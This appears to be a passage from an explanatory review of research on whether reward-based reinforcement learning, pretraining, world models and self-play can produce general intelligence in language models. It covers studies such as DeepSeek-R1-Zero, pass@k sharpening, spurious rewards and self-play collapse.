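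The test can't show which part of Astra's training produced its skill, because Astra had the same pretraining and RL with both harnesses. Training may also explain part of the gap between the harnesses. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness probably removed something Astra had learned to rely on. A model trained to keep good notes might lose much less.

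Astra kept detailed notes that described the games as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up, and used these rules to plan. A language model can thus write down a world model as it plays, without a separate component for one.

### LeCun's modular design

In his slides, LeCun (2022) proposes an agent whose world model is one of six separate modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module computes the agent's "discomfort" in those states, and the agent looks for the actions with the lowest expected cost. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

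*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) divides the cost module into two parts. The intrinsic cost represents basic needs such as hunger and pain, and training cannot change it. The critic learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost.

The intrinsic cost works much like a reward with its sign reversed, and the critic serves the same purpose as the value estimate in temporal-difference learning. No part of V-JEPA 2 learned from the distance to the goal picture, but in LeCun's full design the critic learns from the intrinsic cost. An engineer would have to write that cost, so LeCun's agent would effectively have a human-designed reward.

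However, the agent would use this reward differently from an ordinary RL agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* says that every module is assumed to be differentiable, which means the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost. Suppose the cost of moving a robot's hand to position a is (a − 3)². At a = 2, an agent that only receives a reward gets −1 and must try another position to find out which way is better. LeCun's agent can compute the derivative, 2(a − 3) = −2, which is negative, so increasing a will lower the cost. This requires an accurate world model, since a wrong prediction could send the hand the wrong way.

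### Sutton's OaK design

Sutton also wants agents that plan with a world model, but he wants them to learn it in pursuit of reward. His design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, and the knowledge is about what the options lead to. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps that the agent keeps repeating:

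1. It constructs a feature, which is something it can recognise in its experience.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what the option does.
5. It plans with that model.

The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes how Sutton illustrated this at MIT with a video of a baby exploring its toys. If a toy makes a sound, the baby may try to repeat it. The sound is then the feature, and shaking the toy until it makes the sound is the option. Once the baby knows what shaking the toy does, it can use this in a plan, perhaps to get a parent's attention.

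Options could make distant rewards much easier to find. A blind search through sixty yes-or-no decisions has about 10¹⁸ sequences to try. If an agent has eight options that each cover twenty decisions, chaining three of them gives only 8³ = 512 plans to try. This helps only if one of those plans succeeds, so the benefit depends largely on whether the agent sets itself useful subtasks.

LeCun and Sutton therefore agree that general AI needs a new architecture with a world model and planning, but they disagree about reward. For LeCun, most learning comes from prediction, and the built-in cost mainly sets the agent's goals. Sutton wants reward to drive the learning as well, including the choice of what to learn about. Neither position has much direct evidence yet. Sutton told his MIT audience that he could not show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because it needs reliable continual learning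 and "we don't have it yet".

### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) show why continual learning is difficult. They trained networks on a long series of tasks that did not get harder. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. They were failing to learn new tasks, which is different from forgetting old ones.

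The same thing happened when a system learned from reward. A simulated ant learned to walk using PPO, a standard RL algorithm. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant did worse after each change. With constant friction, its performance still collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the units in its neural network had become inactive, and the network's weights had kept growing.

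Dohare and colleagues largely prevented this by changing the learning rule. Their method, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of little-used units to new random values at each step. In the ant experiments, they combined it with a small penalty on large weights. The ant's reward and environment were the same with either learning rule, so reward was clearly not enough in this case. To keep acquiring the abilities its environment requires, an agent also needs a network that can still learn.

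Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned more slowly. The smallest slowed after the first cycle, but one with 83 million weights didn't slow until after the seventh. By then it had trained on 280 billion tokens, nearly as many as GPT-3, which has about 2,000 times as many weights.

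Larger models thus seem to develop the problem later, but the delay grows more slowly than model size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size alone is unlikely to prevent the problem. It also appeared when they mixed the languages instead of switching between them, and they have not identified a clear cause.

Sutton is more optimistic in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor's podcast, where he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments don't establish this. In one, Dohare and colleagues kept training the network on the old image classes so that forgetting would not affect the result.

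### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against relying on clever design is Sutton's claim in *The Bitter Lesson* that computation eventually beats built-in human knowledge. His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where built-in knowledge helped at first but progress then levelled off. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

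Sutton's bitter lesson is an argument against building in knowledge of the world, such as how objects or space work. He still wants designers to build in methods that can discover such knowledge, and he notes that modern vision networks rely on convolution, which applies the same filter across the whole image. The transformer fits the lesson well because it has no built-in grammar and its advantage over the LSTM grows with computation. The lesson therefore favours some architectures over others, and does not show that architecture is unimportant.

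The warning in Sutton's essay against "building in how we think we think" is harder to apply to the two new designs. LeCun's division of the mind into six modules might be an example of this, but so might OaK, since Sutton, speaking at MIT, defended its self-chosen subtasks as "an insight into what our mental life is like". He could reply that OaK contains only a procedure for finding subtasks, not the subtasks themselves. LeCun could similarly reply that his world model learns its contents from data, but he could not say the same of the intrinsic cost, which designers have to specify.

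The lesson also depends on computation being the resource that becomes plentiful, and it applies less where data are scarce. For example, faster computers would not have given AlphaFold 2 more measured protein structures to learn from, so it made sense to build some knowledge of protein geometry into the network.

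## Language-model experiments that separate reward from pretraining

The comparisons of transformers with recurrent networks held the training objective fixed and changed the network. To find out what reward adds, researchers instead vary the training of the same network. They compare a language model before and after RL, or they give small models different pretraining and then train them all on the same reward.

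### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek revived the case for reward in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues started from a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but has not yet undergone RL (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before applying RL. Guo and colleagues skipped this step because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

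The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them by fixed rules. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a final answer that matched the answer key (or, in programming, code that passed its tests) and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The content of the reasoning had no direct effect on the reward.

Over about 5.3 million training attempts, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how during reinforcement learning. The gains were mostly in subjects with checkable answers. R1-Zero remained weak at writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

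Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, R1-Zero achieved its similar success in a much richer subject by starting from a pretrained model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had seen much written-out reasoning. Some web pages also contained answers that OpenAI's models had generated. Guo and colleagues think this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to pick out and strengthen. The rise in accuracy could therefore mean that reward taught the model to solve new problems, or that the model now did reliably what it could already do occasionally.

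### What pass@k measures

Researchers try to tell these two possibilities apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k indicates which problems the model can solve at all. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any one try, it solves about 72% of them within 128 tries, since 1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72.

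Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems before RL. After RL, it always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but its pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 50%. When training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, researchers say the training has only sharpened the model.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 12% of the problems in 128 tries and 64% in 1,024. Failures are also hard to interpret, because no finite number of tries can distinguish a solution the model would never produce from one it would produce once in a million tries.

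The measure also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. A user without an answer key can't tell which of 128 answers is right. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. Sharpening could therefore enable a system to pursue a distant goal, even if it added no new solutions.

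### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for sharpening. It compares models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen family. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few tries, but the original models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 tries. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

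Luck doesn't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning throughout. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by accident.

Yue and colleagues then tested whether the base model was likely to produce the RL model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The base model's perplexity on the RL model's solutions was about the same as on its own most typical solutions. They conclude that the RL model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

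The perplexity evidence is the weakest part of their case, because it covers only two problems and an average over tokens can hide a few improbable choices. If a solution has 960 tokens with a probability of 0.95 and 40 with a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is only about 1.15, but the chance that the base model would make all 40 of those improbable choices is 10⁻⁴⁰. The base model might still reach the answer by another route, which is why the pass@k results are more convincing.

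Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the successor of R1-Zero, did better than its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues infer that imitation can add reasoning patterns that RL did not. But R1 had itself been trained with RL, so the Qwen model may have learned skills that reward had helped to produce, much as Gato learned skills from RL agents.

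In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison problem by problem. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after RL. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, it solved all 29. This is not very striking, because the original model's sampled answers to these problems were right 23.5% of the time. Problems it almost never solved would have been a harder test.

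Other studies report that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Du and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found this effect with prolonged RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the same for training with a curriculum. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more RL would eventually make a model surpass its base model. When they increased the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

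### Which decisions RL changes

If RL only sharpened a model, making its likely answers likelier, the same effect should be possible without further training. One method, power sampling, raises the answers' probabilities to a power and rescales them to sum to 1. With a power of 4, three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would get about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a Qwen base model with 4 billion weights. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling did not consistently help.

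This counts against the simplest account of sharpening, though not decisively. Power sampling has to approximate because nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible long answers. It worked poorly on long solutions. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

In their main experiment, they ran the base model and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the solution, except that wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the program used the RL model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. The table shows how often the solutions were correct, along with the results of two weaker interventions.

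| Who chooses the tokens | Correct on one try |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

Borrowing one token in 25 from the RL model recovered about 90% of the gain from RL. Borrowing only the opening word recovered about a third, apparently because the RL model began nearly all its solutions with that word and then reasoned at length. Adding reflective words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce the benefit of the later borrowed tokens.

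The base model wrote 96% of each solution, but the tokens borrowed from the RL-trained model had more influence than their 4% share suggests, because each one affects everything that follows. The solutions also became nearly twice as long. The base model already had the skills to carry out a good solution, and RL had taught its counterpart to make certain choices that the base model usually would not make.

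The borrowed choices also reduced variety less than RL itself did. With 256 tries, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. So at least part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may be a side effect of current training methods rather than of learning from reward itself.

Du and colleagues studied how RL changed a model internally by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into often interpretable features. The features that RL strengthened most corresponded to arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the symbols that surround formulas. When the researchers artificially strengthened these features in the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after RL. The share that was correct in any format changed much less.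 Early in training, the model had mainly learned to put its answers where the grading program could find them.

A benchmark that accepts only one answer format can therefore make a gain from RL look like better reasoning when it is mostly better formatting. But when Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

### Rewards that carry no information

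If RL mainly brings out what a model already has, even a meaningless reward might help. In "Spurious Rewards", a study by Shao and colleagues that Du and colleagues cite, accuracy improved even though the rewards were spurious. Shao and colleagues attributed this to habits the models had acquired in pretraining.

This is surprising, because a purely random reward should cancel out. In the earlier example with three possible answers, suppose a coin toss decides whether the sampled answer earns 1 or 0. The update for each answer, weighted by how often the model samples it, then gives

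0.7 × (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) + 0.2 × (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) + 0.1 × (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) = (0, 0, 0).

Halving this for the coin toss makes no difference. A random reward can change the model, but not in any particular direction, so any consistent improvement must come from another part of the training procedure.

One candidate explanation is clipping, GRPO's rule of ignoring further changes once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, for example by more than 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.9, this rule stops decreases at 0.72 but never limits increases, because a 20% rise would take the probability above 1. For a token with a probability of 0.1, it limits both directions equally, at 0.08 and 0.12. This difference could make random rewards gradually favour whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if its usual approach is a good one.

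The effect should therefore depend on the model. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) write that uninformative rewards work when the base model already has a suitable strategy. Model families differ in the strategies they have because their developers pretrain them on different text. They also cite work in which Meta's Llama models responded to RL as well as Qwen models did after training on hundreds of billions of additional tokens rich in mathematics and written-out reasoning.

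In the studies above, an improvement after RL does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the content of the reward, so a comparison with random rewards is a useful control. Most of these studies also rely heavily on Qwen models, so their results may partly reflect what Alibaba put into the pretraining text.

### Pretraining under the experimenter's control

Outsiders don't know exactly what data most large models were pretrained on, and even the developers can't easily tell which skills a model learned from it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models, with 100 million weights, entirely on word problems generated by a program. The program controls how many arithmetic operations a problem needs and can present the same calculation as a story about animals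 in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counts as correct only if every step is correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

The models were pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained with RL on problems in different ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model's pass@128 was already close to its maximum, so it had hardly any room to rise, even though the result looks like the sharpening that Yue and colleagues found.

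The results differed beyond that range. The base model could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, and training on these raised pass@128 by up to 42%. This training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and which were longer than any in either stage of training. The gains vanished when the training problems were too easy or far too hard. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the range of difficulty where training helps the model's edge of competence.

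The researchers also varied how often a type of story appeared in pretraining, always in problems with only two operations. During RL, half of the problems used that type of story, with up to 20 operations. When it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to reason about it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Reward therefore worked only when pretraining had included enough examples of the story type, even though the calculations were the same as in the familiar stories.

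This design comes closer than the sampling comparisons to separating the contributions of the two stages, because the researchers changed one stage while holding the other fixed. But it is less realistic, because the models were trained on only one kind of arithmetic puzzle. A model trained on much of the internet may transfer a skill to an unfamiliar subject more easily.

### Learning to combine skills

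Longer problems require a model to combine operations it already knows. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes earlier work by Yuan and colleagues in which models had learned two functions, f and g, but had never seen them combined. The models then learned through RL to compute f(g(x)), and the skill carried over to new settings. This is probably the clearest published case of reward adding something that pretraining had not supplied.

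Qu tested when this works, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Qu taught three small language models each operation separately, trained some copies on up to 300 examples of combinations as well, and then gave all the copies the same RL. The table shows pass@64 on new combinations before and after RL.

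| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

In the second row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but two learned nothing from reward about combining the operations, because they never produced a complete correct solution and so never received a reward. The third, Google's Gemma, did learn. Qu found that before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. On the test problems it had seemed as incapable as the other two, so pass@k on a test set can miss successes that are rare but still frequent enough to start the learning.

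In the third row, RL raised pass@64 considerably in every model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that RL only sharpens what the base model can already do. That view could still be true if the base models would have reached the same solutions with far more than 64 tries. But it becomes less interesting as the number of tries grows, because even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough tries.

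### RL on unfinished models

Experiments can also vary how much pretraining a model gets before RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then applied RL to each copy, with or without first training it on worked solutions.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. After 10 billion tokens, RL alone gave about the same accuracy as the usual sequence of training on worked solutions and then RL. Applying RL directly to the saved copies raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so the models could solve more problems within 32 tries. When RL came after training on worked solutions, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell.

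Bansal and colleagues infer that sharpening comes not from RL itself but from the worked solutions, which make a model's answers less varied before RL begins. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments included models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL, and the base models still overtook these RL-trained models. The number of tries may explain the difference, since Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 and the base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up. The pretraining could also explain it, because a half-trained model has much more left to learn than a finished one.

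The early successes were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed to improve at all, and the reported figures exclude those runs. Mathematics made up about a fifth of the pretraining text, so even the earliest copy had probably been trained on several hundred million tokens of it. On the harder MATH problems, applying RL directly was less effective. Pretraining on another 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gains from RL much larger, but quadrupling the model's size did not.

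Bansal and colleagues also tested the models on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. RL left the scores essentially unchanged, whereas training on worked solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. This is a practical advantage of RL, but it does not support the idea that reward makes a system general. RL improved the rewarded skill, while the breadth the models had gained in pretraining stayed roughly the same. A reward covering many subjects might do more.

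### Where the results agree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we account for how often the base model already succeeds. Qu argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on the model's state beforehand. If the model solves a kind of problem fairly often, RL mainly makes it more reliable, and pass@k for large k has little room to rise. If it succeeds rarely but has the component skills, RL can extend what it can do within any realistic number of tries. If it practically never succeeds, a reward for correct answers teaches it nothing, as the gradient calculation predicts.

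Qu also proposed measuring the component skills separately to predict how much a model will gain from RL. The experiments don't yet show that this helps. Knowing the component skills was not enough for two of the three models, and some copies trained on only one operation separately, plus 300 combined examples, improved after RL even though they still failed the other operation on its own. How often a model already produced complete solutions predicted its gains better, and Bansal and colleagues found the same in their unfinished models.

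Wang and Chen based a repair method on this dependence on pretraining. They searched the answers of RL-trained models for phrases that usually preceded failure. In a small model, these included "Let's recheck", after which the model rarely recovered. In stronger models, the phrases often named specific operations. For one Qwen model, all 56 of the examined answers that mentioned "the inverse of A", a matrix calculation, were wrong.

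Wang and Chen then retrieved about 35 million tokens of existing pretraining text that contained such phrases, trained the base model on it, and ran the same RL again. At the same point in training, the Qwen model now used "the inverse of A" in 2,219 answers, half of them correct. The overall gains were modest, such as 2.0 points on GSM8K in the best-tested case. Training on the retrieved text beat training on the same amount of other pretraining text in 10 of 11 comparisons, although most of these rest on a single run. The first round of RL had not fixed these failures, but a little more training on next-token prediction made them easier to fix with RL.

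When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, one side always won, so it got useful results from its first game even though it started with random moves. A language model, by contrast, has to get its first successes from pretraining. In the language-model experiments, reward was therefore not enough by itself, and how much it could add depended on what the model had already learned from prediction.

These results don't show that reward is a minor ingredient. Nobody has shown that more pretraining alone would have taken R1-Zero's base model from 15.6% to 77.9% at a comparable cost. The controlled experiments use models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than that base model, relatively short RL runs, and mostly problems with a single correct answer. They provide little evidence about long tasks in which a system acts, sees the results and tries again. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack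 of such interaction may explain why RL added so little in their tests.

### Reward during pretraining

Some researchers want to use reward much earlier, during pretraining. Han and colleagues state the strongest version of this view in their paper's title, "General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining". Another proposal is called "Reinforcement Pre-Training".

Replacing the usual objective with a reward for each correctly predicted word would be a bad idea because the model would learn most slowly about the words it found hardest to predict, as in the three-answer example. Reward makes more sense if the model writes out some reasoning before predicting the next word. The text contains the next word but not the reasoning that would have led a reader to expect it, so the model has no reasoning to copy. A reward for the correct word could still strengthen whichever reasoning led to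 it.

Such a reward would not need an answer key, because any text could supply the answers. People would still have designed the reward, and the knowledge in it would come from the people who wrote the text.

Bansal and colleagues provide some support for using reward earlier. When only one worked solution per problem was available, they got their best pass@32 by averaging the updates from RL and from that solution at every step, instead of using one method after the other. This is evidence that the two kinds of training work well together, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires reward in pretraining. Even the earliest copy of the model they trained with RL had already learned from 4 billion tokens by prediction alone, and some of the RL runs at that stage failed. To support the claim that pretraining needs reward, researchers would have to show that models pretrained only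 by prediction reach a limit that no amount of later RL can remove.

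## Language models that set and mark their own tasks

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without worked solutions, but people had collected its questions and supplied the final answers. In 2025 researchers began to remove the need for these human-supplied questions and answers by letting a language model write the problems it learns from. A model that invents a problem also needs a way to find the correct answer, whereas in board-game self-play the rules determine who won.

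### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used computer programs as problems, because anyone can find out what a program does by running it. One language model plays two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, for example, an input of 5 gives an output of 11. The solver then has to work out a missing part:

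- the output, given the program and the input
- an input that would produce the output, given the program
- the program, given several inputs with their outputs and a short description. The interpreter tests the solver's program on further examples.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of tries in which the solver succeeds, but it earns nothing if s is 0 or 1. With eight tries, a problem solved once earns the proposer 0.875, and one solved seven times earns it 0.125. The proposer therefore earns most from hard problems that the solver can sometimes solve. Both roles also lose points for badly formatted responses. RL updates the model on both roles together, and the proposer then sees some of its earlier problems and has to write different ones.

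Zhao and colleagues' best-known result comes from a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen that specialises in code. Although it practised only on programs, its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. The average of the two areas was 50.4%, 1.8 points higher than the best comparison model, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. But that model started from the ordinary version of Qwen. When Absolute Zero also started from the ordinary version, it scored only about 46.8%, 1.8 points lower than the comparison model. Its lead therefore depends partly on the starting model.

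The gains also grew with the starting model's size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 points with 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from ordinary RL on human-selected problems. This fits the earlier evidence that the gains from reward depend heavily on pretraining.

"Zero data" therefore means that people supplied no problems for the RL stage. Zhao and colleagues did provide one example program, which only returned its input, but they say the model could have started without it. They still needed a pretrained model, which had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. People also built the interpreter and chose the three kinds of problem.

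### R-Zero and rewards from agreement

A code interpreter can't produce the answers to most questions in ordinary language, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. As *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail, two copies of a pretrained model take turns training. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer becomes the answer key, and the solver earns 1 for an answer that matches it and 0 otherwise.

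If a share s of the answers agree with the most common one, the challenger earns

min(s, 1 − s),

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Without the penalty, a question earns 0.5 if half the answers agree but only 0.1 if nine in ten do. The challenger thus looks for questions that leave the solver unsure.

Huang and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 8 billion weights gained 3.8 points on general reasoning benchmarks after three rounds of this training. In Li and colleagues' tests, a smaller Qwen model's average score across seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1%.

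A model can learn from a vote among its own answers when the right answer is the one it gives most often. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly win the vote with enough tries, and training on the result will make the model more reliable. But if one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time, it will usually win, and training will teach the model to stop giving the right answer.

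Other methods pay each answer according to its share of the group. If k of n answers agree, counting the answer itself, each of the k earns

k/n.

Suppose a program prints 12, but all 16 sampled answers are 14. Each wrong answer earns 16/16 = 1, the highest possible reward. If one of the 16 had been 12, that correct answer would have earned 1/16, the lowest possible reward. Once all the answers agree, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so it can't correct the error.

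The three-answer example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the third answer right, shows how a model gets into this position. In a large group, the rewards for agreement are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 as well, and their average is 0.54. The average update to each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and this average:

(0.7 × 0.16, 0.2 × −0.34, 0.1 × −0.44) ≈ (0.11, −0.07, −0.04).

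Unlike a reward for correctness, the reward for agreement raises only the score of the most common wrong answer.

Confidence rewards have the same weakness. They are higher for answers the model considers more probable, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 gets the same reward as a right answer with that probability. These rewards work only as well as the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are right.

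### When self-play collapses

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better reward is enough to keep self-play stable. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on two tasks. In the coding task, the proposer writes a Python program with an input, and the solver predicts what the program prints. The synthetic task is similar but uses a tiny language with 15 operators, such as addition and "greater than". This language was not in the model's pretraining data, and every valid expression in it evaluates to exactly one whole number.

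Pu and colleagues varied three parts of the system:

- **The filter.** When it was on, the coding problems had to run successfully and give the same output twice before the solver could train on them. When it was off, any response in a readable format was admitted.
- **The solver's reward.** It was either grounded, meaning that the solver had to match the interpreter's output, or based on the solver's agreement with itself.
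- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer earned more when the solver failed. A grounded version judged failure by the interpreter's output, and the other version by the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

The table gives the final accuracy in all seven configurations they ran.

| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Coding task | Synthetic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
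| On | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claimed output | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claimed output | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Model before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

On the coding task, the filter mattered far more than the reward. A solver that never learned the right answers still improved almost as much as one that did, as long as the filter was in place. Without the filter, every solver lost nearly all of its original ability and also got worse on tests of finding inputs and writing code.

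The solvers that learned from self-agreement failed in the way the 16 wrong answers suggest. Within about 200 steps, a solver's repeated answers to the same question nearly all matched, but they were almost always wrong.

The solvers with a grounded reward failed because many of the Python problems had no stable answer. For example, a program's output can change between runs if it depends on the random numbers Python uses to order a set. No solver can learn to predict such an output. Pu and colleagues' formula even rewards the proposer for these programs, since it gives the highest reward when the solver always fails. Absolute Zero's rule gives no reward for a problem that is never solved, so it might have reduced this incentive. The experiment therefore shows only that none of the tested rewards could replace the filter.

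The synthetic language can't produce unstable outputs, so solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy there without a filter. Pu and colleagues say the language itself acts as the filter. Some proposals could still be invalid, for instance because they divide by zero, which probably explains why self-agreement failed even in this language. A solver with a grounded reward gains nothing from an invalid problem, but one rewarded for agreeing with itself can always get that reward by repeating a made-up answer.

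The tests on the synthetic task used only 150 problems, so the standard error of each score is about 0.04. The rise from 0.53 to about 0.60 with the filter could be partly luck, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be explained by chance.

More surprisingly, when the filter was off and the solver learned from self-agreement, the coding runs collapsed faster with a grounded proposer. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer writing clean, well-structured problems, on which the solver's answers quickly come to agree. This explanation is less secure than the main result, because they also say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which seems to point the other way. In addition, the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher accuracy on the synthetic task.

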